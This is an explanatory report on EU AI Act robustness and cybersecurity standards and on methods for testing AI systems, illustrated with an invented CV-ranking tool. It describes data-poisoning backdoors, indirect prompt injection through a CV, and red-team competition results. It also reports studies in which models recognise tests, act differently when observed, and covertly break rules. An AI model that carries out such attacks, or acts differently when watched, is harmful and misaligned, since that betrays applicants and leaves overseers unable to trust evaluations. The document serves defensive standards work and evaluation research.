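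In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The software also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The Board concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone.

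The developers had left an ordinary situation out of the intended domain, and the software handled a changing label badly. Nobody had tampered with the camera images, so a proof that no tiny change to an image could alter its label would not have prevented what happened.

Shifts between institutions can be just as serious. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis warning system on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. It gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 63% of the time, whereas the developer had reported 76 to 83%. At the study's alert threshold, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Differences between the patients may explain part of the gap, but so may different definitions of sepsis and of a timely warning, so the two figures may not measure the same aspect of performance.

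*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found similar results in a more systematic test of 204 models under 213 conditions. Robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, often carried over little or not at all to new collections of real photographs. Training on larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped.

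Small numerical changes are worth testing where an attacker can control the input or a sensor adds noise, and researchers can compare the results precisely. But these tests should not provide the main measure of robustness for most high-risk systems. The provider should choose test conditions based on the risk register and failures in use. The part 3 draft supports both approaches. It describes a top-down process that divides the intended domain into conditions such as weather and lighting, and a bottom-up process that starts with problems observed in the field.

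### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's page *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. Like the oversight duties, it applies to hiring systems from December 2027. It applies to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the annotated *Article 15* on the AI Act Documents website.

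The article sets no figures itself but requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must state the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to do the same for robustness. The provider of the ranking tool could therefore state "98% of dates read correctly" without adding that the figure is 74% for one common layout, so employers should ask for both figures.

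Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) contrasts this with the "appropriate level" required elsewhere in the article. Read literally, "as possible" would require a provider to keep improving resilience regardless of expense or other aims, while "appropriate" allows the provider to weigh resilience against them.

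The article allows backup and fail-safe plans, so the model does not have to handle every problem itself. For example, the ranking tool could pass any CV it can't process reliably to a recruiter. The part 3 draft accepts such organisational measures, but the provider then has to test how reliably the tool detects those CVs. Systems that keep learning need protection against feedback loops, which can arise when a tool learns from interviews that its own rankings helped to arrange. The article's rules on attackers who tamper with data or models fall under cybersecurity.

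European standards on this article are at an early stage. In a non-binding guide to robustness, AESIA refers to a planned second part of the trustworthiness framework that would cover accuracy and robustness. CEN-CENELEC has since made transparency the second part. On 4 August 2026, 16 months before the duties for hiring systems begin, it started separate projects on accuracy and robustness, planned as EN 18229-4 and EN 18229-5 respectively.

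In its request, the Commission asks for at least a range of technical options and guidance on applying them. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can be specific enough, and propose lists of relevant perturbations for each sector, with a shared repository to which providers can add new methods. Bisconti and Galisai similarly suggest libraries of stress tests, with periodic updates required by the standards. Either would help a small provider that doesn't know where to start. The maintainers would have to be independent, however, because providers have an incentive to contribute tests that their own products pass.

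### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Nolte and colleagues cite research for and against the view that robustness always reduces accuracy. If it did, a provider could not maximise both, and "appropriate" would have to mean a compromise.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) constructed a classification problem in which accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict. One feature of each input predicts the correct label 95% of the time, and an attacker cannot usefully change it. Many other features are each only slightly informative, but together they almost always predict the correct label, and an attacker can reverse all of them with small changes. They proved that any classifier with 99% normal accuracy on this problem has at most 19% accuracy under attack. A classifier that used only the dependable feature would be 95% accurate with or without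 an attack.

Real images may not have this structure. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance between images of different classes. In CIFAR-10, any two such images differ by at least 0.21 in some colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack changes values by only 0.03. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on these images must therefore exist, although current training methods don't find it. The gap between 94% and 99% normal accuracy on CIFAR-10 seems to reflect a limit of those methods more than an unavoidable trade-off.

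Under natural distribution shift, the two properties often improve together. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that models with higher accuracy on the original data usually did better on shifted data too. More varied training data could help the ranking tool read unusual CVs without making it worse at ordinary ones.

Where a provider does face a trade-off, average accuracy can be misleading. Suppose one version of the tool reads 98% of ordinary CVs and 70% of unusual ones correctly, and another reads 95% and 90%. The first version makes fewer mistakes overall as long as less than about 13% of CVs are unusual. But if the unusual layouts come mainly from people who trained abroad, its errors would disproportionately affect those applicants, and a provider that chose it would also have to justify the choice under the rules on bias.

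## Security of models, data and prompts

Robustness tests mostly concern the inputs a system receives, but an attacker can also tamper with training data, copy the model, or hide instructions in the material it processes. Ordinary software security is still necessary, because someone with a stolen password can copy a model, but it doesn't stop attacks through channels that have to stay open. For example, the job-application ranking tool has to accept CVs from strangers, and any language model inside it was probably trained on web pages that outsiders could edit. Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software, because an engineer can correct a faulty line of code but can't simply delete something harmful a model has learned, which is spread across millions or billions of numbers.

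### Attacks that passwords don't stop

NIST's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), which ETSI cites under its principle on threats, sorts attacks largely by the attacker's aim. The attacker may want to make a system fail, corrupt its output, extract private information or, with generative AI, misuse the system for other purposes. The descriptions below mostly follow CEN/CLC/JTC 21's draft European standard *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282), and the examples are invented.

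| Attack | What the attacker does | What it threatens | Example in the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulates data that the model learns from or looks up | Correct output | The tool learns to favour one agency's applicants |
| Model poisoning | Tampers with the model or a ready-made component | Correct output | A free CV-reading component has a hidden fault |
| Model inversion | Infers sensitive facts about the training data from the outputs | Privacy | Someone reconstructs part of a past applicant's career |
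| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | Privacy | A manager learns that an employee has applied elsewhere |
| Model theft | Copies the model, or enough of it, directly or through repeated queries | The provider's investment and secrets | A competitor sells an imitation |
| Indirect prompt injection | Puts instructions into material that the system will read | Correct output, and anything the system can access | A CV contains a sentence addressed to the tool |

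ETSI defines data poisoning more narrowly than the European draft, as malicious data in training datasets. If someone adds a bogus college to the online register that the ranking tool consults, that is data poisoning under the European draft but not under ETSI's definition, although the effect on the ranking is the same.

### Seventy-two provisions

ETSI's European Standard EN 304 223 sets baseline requirements against these attacks. It grew out of the UK government's code of practice on AI cyber security, which went through a global consultation in 2024, according to Wired-Gov. Cadzow, chair of the responsible ETSI committee, writes in the slides *Polish presidency AI workshop* that the specification TS 104 223 is based on that consultation. ETSI published the specification in April 2025 and turned it into the European Standard eight months later. National standards bodies had until 30 September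 2026 to publish the European Standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reports 72 trackable items under the specification's 13 principles. The European Standard also has 72 provisions, of which 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should". In the table, "provider" means ETSI's "developer" and "deployer" means its "system operator". A data custodian is whoever controls the permissions and integrity of a system's data.

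| Phase | Principle | Mainly responsible | With "shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Provider, deployer, custodian | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security | Provider, deployer | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Provider, deployer | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Provider, deployer | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Provider, deployer, custodian | 6 | 1 |
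| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Provider, deployer | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Provider, deployer, custodian | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Provider | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Provider, deployer | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Inform and support users | Deployer, in most provisions | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Supply updates and patches | Provider, deployer | 2 | 2 |
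| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | Provider, deployer | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Provider, deployer | 2 | 0 |

Most of the mandatory requirements concern preparation. Organisations must train staff, list their assets, control access, keep development separate from other work, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and plan for incidents. In the maintenance phase, recommendations outnumber requirements by five to three, although many attacks would be discovered in that phase.

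Several provisions combine a requirement with a recommendation. A deployer must log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs is only recommended, so a deployer can conform without reading them. A provider must test a system's security before release, but using independent testers and passing the findings on to deployers are only recommended. Testing for model inversion, in which users reconstruct training data from a model's outputs, is also only recommended, so a provider could arguably conform without doing it. The provisions on prompts overlap confusingly, since one requires an audit trail that covers how the provider manages prompts over the life cycle, while another only recommends a log of changes to them.

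ETSI also names end-users and "affected entities" among its stakeholders. End-users, such as the recruiters, have one firm duty, to protect sensitive data. The definition of affected entities covers people who are "not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on their output. A rejected applicant is directly affected, so on a literal reading she belongs to none of the groups. This looks like a drafting error, but it makes little practical difference, because the only provision that mentions affected entities is a recommendation to support them during and after an incident.

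### How little poison is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

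The 250 documents that poisoned the 13-billion-parameter model made up only 0.00016% of its training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models safer. A standard that tolerated 0.01% of suspicious text would allow about 60 times as much as this attack used, so any limit on poisoned data has to be set as a number of documents rather than a percentage.

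Spot checks are nearly useless when poisoned documents are this rare. The largest model's training text contained 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If the average document had 1,000 tokens, about one document in a million would be poisoned. A reviewer who read 10,000 random documents would have a 1% chance of coming across a poisoned one, and would have to read more than three million for a 95% chance.

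The experiment has limits. It made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance, and subtler behaviour may need more poisoned data. Its largest model was also small by current standards. In a further test, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not examine whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoors that persisted through an otherwise clean version of that training. The provider of the ranking tool therefore can't assume that the supplier of its language model has removed any backdoors through later training.

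### One poisoned dataset, six steps

Suppose the provider trains the ranking tool partly on public careers pages, and an attacker has poisoned some of them. The tool now gives a high rank to any CV that contains a certain phrase. EN 304 223 has provisions relevant to this attack at six points.

| Step | Verb | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record where the data came from | "Shall" for how and where; "should" for each page's address and date | Use of a page that someone later reports | Poison that nobody reports |
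| Check and clean the data | "Shall" | Crude or repetitive junk | Documents that read like ordinary pages |
| Publish hashes of the model's components | "Shall" | Tampering after release | Poison already in the model |
| Re-run evaluations on a released model before using it | "Shall" | A substituted model or a general fall in quality | A backdoor whose trigger isn't in the tests |
| Log use and analyse the logs | "Shall" log; "should" analyse | Strange rankings, and the applicants they affected | A trigger that nobody has used yet |
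| Restore a known good state | "Should" | Nothing, though it can end the harm | Poison that is in every saved version |

ETSI accepts that anyone who discovers poisoned data will probably do so after training, "if at all". Records of where and when the data was collected matter most at that point. Suppose a careers website warns in June that an attacker altered its pages on 10 March. A provider that copied the pages on 3 March is unaffected by that attack, but one that copied them on 20 March has to investigate. A provider that didn't record the date may have to retrain the model to be safe. Software that collects web pages can record addresses and times automatically with almost no effort, so ETSI could reasonably have made this a requirement.

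A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. If the provider calculates the hash from a poisoned model, every customer's copy will still match it. A matching hash shows that the customer received the file the provider released, but not that the file was sound.

Evaluations miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger, so testing it on another thousand ordinary CVs would not expose the backdoor. Re-running the evaluations would help detect whether someone had swapped the model for a worse one.

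Someone reviewing the logs might notice that applicants whose CVs contain the phrase rank unusually high, but one such applicant in third place out of 900 would probably not attract attention. The logs become much more useful once somebody has identified the phrase, because the employer can then search for every CV that contained it and review those vacancies. Restoring an earlier version of the tool is quick if one exists from before the poisoning. If the provider has used the same collection of pages since the first release, there is no clean version to restore, and the employer has to manage without the tool until the provider has retrained it.

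None of the six steps would reliably find the backdoor before the tool went on sale. They mainly shorten the time between discovery and repair. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends choosing trusted sources over anonymous web text to lower the chance of poisoning, and monitoring the finished system's behavior because nobody can guarantee clean data. The provider of a ranking tool could follow the first recommendation by training on records from employers it knows, but the developer of a general language model needs far more text than trusted sources can supply.

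### Instructions hidden in a CV

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) points out that telling the model to ignore instructions inside documents makes prompt injection harder but does not remove this underlying weakness. The introduction to ETSI EN 304 223 lists indirect prompt injection as a risk, but none of the standard's 72 provisions names it.

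Measured resistance to prompt injection has swung widely in under two years. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed, pre-written attacks had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. That autumn, researchers who adapted their attacks to each defence raised the success rate against 12 defences from almost zero to over 90%. A year later, fewer than 1% of attacks collected from human competitors succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues then found that a more capable automated attacker could still reliably mislead models that had looked robust in public tests.

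*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition, run with developers and the British and American government AI institutes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from its user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Competitors could see the whole conversation before they attacked, which real attackers usually can't, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for attacks in a single step. But a real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

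*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested ready-made attacks on agents carrying out long tasks on a computer. Across 19 models, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. The average includes small and old models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is a poor guide to the newest agents. The comparison of defences is more useful. On a set of cases where attacks often worked, firmer instructions to the model cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but also made the agents somewhat worse at their ordinary work, to a degree that varied by model. Separate guard models, which screen text for threats, left the success rate at about 44%.

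All these figures depend on how the tester defines success. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* rescored the same records of agents' actions in two ways. Counting an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker was targeting, regardless of how, gave a success rate of 21.7%. Checking the details of each action gave 1.2%. Another fault removed 91% of the attacks before the agent saw them but still counted them as trials, which would make a system look safer than it was. One model with a reported attack success rate of 62.8% had followed none of the injected instructions, although it had read them in 41 of 43 cases.

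A success rate also doesn't measure how much harm a successful attack can do. Suppose one version of the ranking tool can only write a score, while another can also search the other applications and send email. A hidden instruction in a CV could change one applicant's rank in the first version, but could make the second send 900 career histories to a stranger. Both versions could have the same success rate in a test. EN 304 223 requires providers and deployers to give a system only the permissions it needs and to assess the risks of those permissions. This is probably its most valuable provision on prompt injection, because it limits the damage even when the attack goes undetected.

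### Whether an assessor could measure conformity

None of the 72 provisions contains a numerical limit. Many don't need one, because an assessor can check whether a provider has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, or whether a model file matches its hash. Others describe an outcome, such as the requirement that providers and deployers "shall" ensure that systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. The provision doesn't specify how strong the attacks are or how often the system may fail. If read literally, it may be impossible for any current language model to meet. An assessor would then have to fail every product or apply a limit that isn't in the text.

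Deployers have to apply controls to the risks they identify, but the standard also lets them consider, among other things, "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Suppose an employer would have to pay €20,000 a year for a control that protects applicants' stored CVs, and expects a leak to cost it less than that. It could decline the control, record its reasoning and still claim to conform, although the applicants would bear most of the harm from a leak.

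A baseline that is also meant for small organisations has to make some allowance for cost, since a charity with three employees can't pay for the defences of a bank. But ETSI could have let deployers choose controls based on cost while still requiring some protection for people outside the organisation.

Two companion documents are meant to make the provisions easier to apply. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) explains each provision of TS 104 223 with scenarios and practical solutions. It is written for large companies, small firms, charities, local authorities and people who plan to buy AI services. A provider unsure what "checks and sanitisation" of data could involve can start there. But because the guide is a technical report, it can't be used to settle a dispute about whether the provider's checks were good enough.

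TS 104 216, on conformance assessment, is the more important document because, without a shared method, two competent assessors could examine the same tool and reach opposite conclusions about whether it withstands attack. ETSI's EN 304 223 describes it as guidance on how to evaluate and validate systems against the provisions. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026, after ETSI had published EN 304 223, that TS 104 216 was still in development.

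Adding a fixed limit would not solve this on its own. If ETSI had capped successful prompt injections at 1% in mid-2025, leading models could have met the limit against the fixed attacks then in use, but would have failed badly against that autumn's adaptive attacks. As with robustness tests on images, a test report should name the attacks and state the effort behind them, so that buyers can see whether a rate of 0.5% came from a week of work by skilled attackers or from an old list of phrases. For prompt injection, it should also state what the attackers knew about the system and how the tester scored the results. Small providers may find it expensive to keep such tests up to date.

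### The draft for the AI Act

JTC 21's draft, prEN 18282, is meant to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which covers the cybersecurity of high-risk systems. It deals only with weaknesses specific to AI, whereas EN 304 223 also includes general security measures such as access control and incident plans. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027.

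The CEN/CLC/JTC 21 draft sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks for each of five groups of threats: data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause errors, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. A further clause covers generative AI, and the definitions include direct and indirect prompt injection. Other clauses cover testing resistance to poisoning, testing confidentiality, stating what the attacker is assumed to know, and setting acceptance criteria. EN 304 223 mostly leaves these matters open. According to its scope, the CEN/CLC/JTC 21 draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure works.

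If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft also lets providers use another and justify the choice in their technical documentation. It defines cybersecurity risk in terms of loss or disruption from an incident affecting the AI system. A note to the definition refers to harm to an organisation, which is also the focus of ISO/IEC 23894. However, the introduction mentions harm to people's health, safety and rights, and the results are supposed to feed into the provider's wider risk management.

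Acceptance criteria for poisoning will be particularly hard to write. The provider of the ranking tool could plant harmless marked documents in a copy of its training data and count how many its checks find. But even if the checks find 90%, an attacker only has to plant 2,500 documents if 250 surviving ones are enough for a backdoor. An attacker who learns what the checks look for may need fewer, because they will plant only the kind of document the checks miss.

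## Testing an AI system

Testers must plan, run and interpret a test for each property in a standard. In ordinary software testing, they enter an input, compare the output with the specified result and report a fault if the two differ. ISO/IEC and ETSI have adapted this procedure for AI, where the correct result is often unclear.

### Why software tests do not carry over unchanged

Testers call a source of correct answers a test oracle. According to ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 11* (2020), the difficulty of finding one is the main challenge in testing AI-based systems. Testers can check payroll software by adding up the wages by hand, but no specification settles whether the job-application ranking tool should rank an applicant 40th or 60th out of 900. Comparing its ranks with the decisions of past recruiters only measures agreement with people who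 may have been wrong.

A machine-learning system's outputs can vary between runs, and some errors are normal. ETSI therefore argues in its technical report TR 103 910 (2025) that a single failed test does not prove that the system has a fault. Testers have to judge the failure rate instead. They also have to test the system again after a repair, because retraining a model to fix one behaviour can damage another.

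The measured failure rate depends on which inputs the testers choose. Suppose the tool is tested on 50 CVs with ordinary layouts and 50 with unusual ones, and it misreads one of the ordinary CVs and 15 of the unusual ones. It has failed 16% of the tests. But if only 5% of real applications have unusual layouts, the expected failure rate in use is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30%, or 3.4%. ETSI recommends weighting tests this way. The provider should also publish the 30% failure rate for unusual layouts.

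A model's behaviour comes mostly from its training data, while its program code is short and generic. Software testers often measure coverage, such as the share of code that their tests have run, but a test with a handful of CVs could run every line of a CV-ranking model's code. Researchers have instead proposed counting the units of a neural network that the tests activate. An ETSI report cites a study in which raising this kind of coverage did little to improve robustness. The report recommends testing the data, the labels and the training process as well as the model.

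### Choosing tests from risks

The main international document is ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025). It applies an older series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. It requires testing to follow part 2 of that series, on test processes, and test records to follow part 3, on documentation. Part 4 provides techniques for designing tests.

Under TS 42119-2, the provider starts from a list of risks, much like the risk register described earlier. It identifies whether each risk comes from the data, the model, the inputs, the outputs or the way people develop and use the system. It then rates the risks and chooses tests to match. ISO/IEC add a data level and a model level to the usual levels of software testing. The risks and tests below are invented.

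| Test level | What testers examine | Risk in the ranking tool | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Small pieces of code | The date converter swaps days and months | Enter dates with known answers |
| Data quality | The data behind the model | The archive contains few applicants over 55 | Compare ages in the archive with those of current applicants |
| Model | The trained model alone | The model marks down career gaps | Remove the gaps from 500 CVs and compare the scores |
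| Integration | Parts working together | The model treats an unreadable job history as no experience | Send damaged CVs through the CV reader and the model |
| System | The complete tool | A large vacancy overloads it | Submit 5,000 applications in an hour |
| Acceptance | The tool in its users' hands | Recruiters take a score of 0.41 for a 41% chance of success | Watch recruiters use it on an old vacancy |

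Data quality tests mostly take place during design and development, and acceptance tests take place just before or during deployment. ISO/IEC call it essential to repeat the model tests periodically during operation. ETSI's report adds a separate level of testing for the training pipeline, the software that prepares the data and trains the model. This is sensible because a pipeline that lets test CVs into the training data would inflate every later test result.

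The approach depends on a complete list of risks, and a provider can miss one because of how a term is defined. TS 42119-2 defines concept drift as a change in the input data that makes a model perform worse, so a tester who relies on that definition could overlook a change in what the employer wants. Like ETSI's TS 104 008, the specification also lets a provider accept a risk instead of testing for it.

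### The parts still missing

TS 42119-2 describes three companion documents in the present tense, but none of them had been published by June 2026, according to ISO's catalogue.

| Document | Subject | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing | Published November 2025 |
| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation | Second draft, awaiting approval |
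| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Registered project |
| TS 42119-8 | Generative systems that answer text prompts with text | Registered project |
| TS 4213 | Performance of classification models | Published 2022; under revision |

The draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* reached the approval stage on 6 February 2026, according to its Serbian catalogue entry. Part 7 of the series is due to cover planning, attack methods and reporting for red teaming, in which people or software deliberately try to make a system fail. Part 8 is meant to build on "existing standards", but both of its examples, part 7 and a standard on evaluating language systems, were still unfinished in June. Testers need shared methods most for language models, but these will probably be among the last systems to get them.

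ISO/IEC 4213 deals with performance measures. A simple measure can give a useless system a high score. If 30 of 900 applicants are suitable, a tool that rejects everyone is right 96.7% of the time. The 2022 edition covers only classification (sorting items into categories), while the revision adds regression, clustering and recommendation. Recommendation is the closest match for the ranking tool, because order matters. Suppose two tools each put 15 suitable people in their top 20, but one places them 1st to 15th and the other 6th to 20th. A recruiter who reads only the first ten applications will see ten suitable people with the first tool and five with the second.

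### A new name, the same rank

Metamorphic testing partly avoids the need for an oracle by checking how outputs relate to one another. A tester may not know an applicant's correct rank, but she does know that it shouldn't change with the applicant's name. This expected relationship is called a metamorphic relation. For the ranking tool, the test could work like this:

1. The tester takes 500 old CVs that ranked close to the interview cut-off, from many different vacancies.
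2. She makes a copy of each and replaces the name with one more common in an ethnic minority. She changes it in the email address and references too, but leaves everything else alone.
3. She ranks the original and the copy separately against the same rivals, using the same version and settings.
4. She counts how many applicants cross the cut-off, and in which direction.

Suppose changing the names changes the result for 40 applicants, of whom 31 lose their interview and 9 gain one. If only random variation between runs had caused these changes, about as many applicants should have gained an interview as lost one. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests, so the names almost certainly made a difference.

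A test that changes an input and expects the same output is valid only if the change shouldn't affect the correct answer. ETSI suggests that flipping an image of a handwritten digit horizontally or vertically should not change a model's answer. But a 6 flipped both ways is a 9, so a tester who applied both flips would fail a model for reading the digit correctly. Swapping names to test for bias is safer, though a name can also suggest a person's age or class, so the tester should use many names for each group.

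A tool that wrongly ranked applicants by postcode could also pass a test that changes only their names. Testers therefore need several relations. For example, adding a required forklift licence to an application should never lower the applicant's rank, and the order in which applications arrive shouldn't affect the ranking. ETSI accepts that metamorphic testing doesn't yet provide the scale and efficiency needed for comprehensive testing.

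### Three thousand clean tests

Some failures are so rare that a test may not produce any. If a system fails with probability *p* in each test, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the ranking tool handles 3,000 CVs without attaching a score to the wrong applicant, the tester can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.1%. With one failure in 3,000, the bound rises to about 0.16%. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 900 mix-ups if employers used the tool for 1,000 vacancies with 900 applicants each.

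The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 CVs are 100 CVs in 30 slightly different versions each, the results within each set may be nearly identical, and the bound could be closer to 3% than 0.1%. The bound also applies only to inputs like those tested, so testing English CVs provides no bound for Polish ones.

A provider can also defeat the rule by repeating the test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, so a provider that ran 14 such batches would have about an even chance of getting at least one batch without failures to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found a similar practice on a popular public leaderboard, where Meta privately tested 27 model variants before releasing Llama 4. Test reports should therefore include every run, not just the best.

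For very rare failures, the number of tests needed becomes impractical, since showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimated how likely each prompt in a smaller set was to produce bad output, then extrapolated from the prompts with the highest probabilities to much larger numbers of prompts. This requires far less testing, but the forecast still depends on the test prompts resembling those in real use.

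Red teams search for failures rather than sampling typical inputs, so the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to their results. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a public competition whose entrants got nearly all of the 22 agents to break their rules in most of the ways tested, usually within 10 to 100 attempts. A red team that stopped after five attempts could have reported that many of these agents were safe.

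### Whether the scores can be trusted

Even a large, well-planned test can overstate a system's ability if the system has seen the questions before. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, consists of 500 real problems from public software projects, and the solutions are also public. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the description of a problem and asked which file contained the bug. The highest accuracy was 76% on the benchmark's problems but 53% on problems from other projects, which suggests that the models partly remembered the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original solutions. It also found that many of the problems it audited had tests that rejected correct answers.

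The provider of the ranking tool has a less obvious version of this problem. People often apply for several jobs, so if the provider splits its archive at random, the same person's CV may end up in both the training and the test data. The provider should keep all of a person's applications in the same set, and test on applications more recent than those used for training.

Laboratories can also get different results for what seems to be the same model. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. In April 2025, Epoch AI, which built the test, measured about 10% for the version OpenAI had released. Both figures may have been correct, because the released model was different, and OpenAI may have used more computing power and an earlier set of problems. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic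 coding evals* (2026), Anthropic found that changing only the computing resources available to an agent during a test changed scores by six percentage points. For a buyer, a three-point difference between two products tested by different laboratories is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Automated graders are another source of error. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI agents, gave 18 programming tasks from real projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, 2025). Its work passed the automated tests 38% of the time, but human reviewers judged that none of it was ready to use without changes. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that rewriting harmful answers in a different style could raise a language model grader's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. Testers should have people mark a random sample of the same answers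 and publish how often their marks match the grader's.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model might behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test conversation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

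There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). The rate of covert actions by o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and experiments that changed this reasoning showed that awareness of a test made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, though how much is unknown. Developers have since replaced these models, but newer ones are unlikely to be worse at recognising a test.

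This undermines the 3/*n* rule, and a larger sample can't fix the problem. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, three thousand results without a failure support a low failure rate only for situations it classifies as tests. Realistic test material helps. The provider of the ranking tool can use real applications in the employer's format instead of tidy invented CVs, and compare the results with logs from operation. Realistic tests are harder to build for an agent that can send email or spend money, because the tester can't let it do real damage.

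### What the public institutes have learned

National AI institutes have run joint tests to find out how far their methods agree. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes an exercise led by Singapore, in which participants from nine jurisdictions tested two models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts. The models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm, as did the automated grader's reliability compared with human reviewers. A grader that has been checked only in English may therefore be unreliable in another language, such as Telugu. The participants recommended translations adapted to local culture, clearer instructions for human reviewers and more thorough checks of the automated grader's instructions.

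A later exercise tested agents for data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks. Because agent testing was so new, the participants focused on methods rather than the models' results. This means that governments were still learning how to run such tests while companies were already selling agents.

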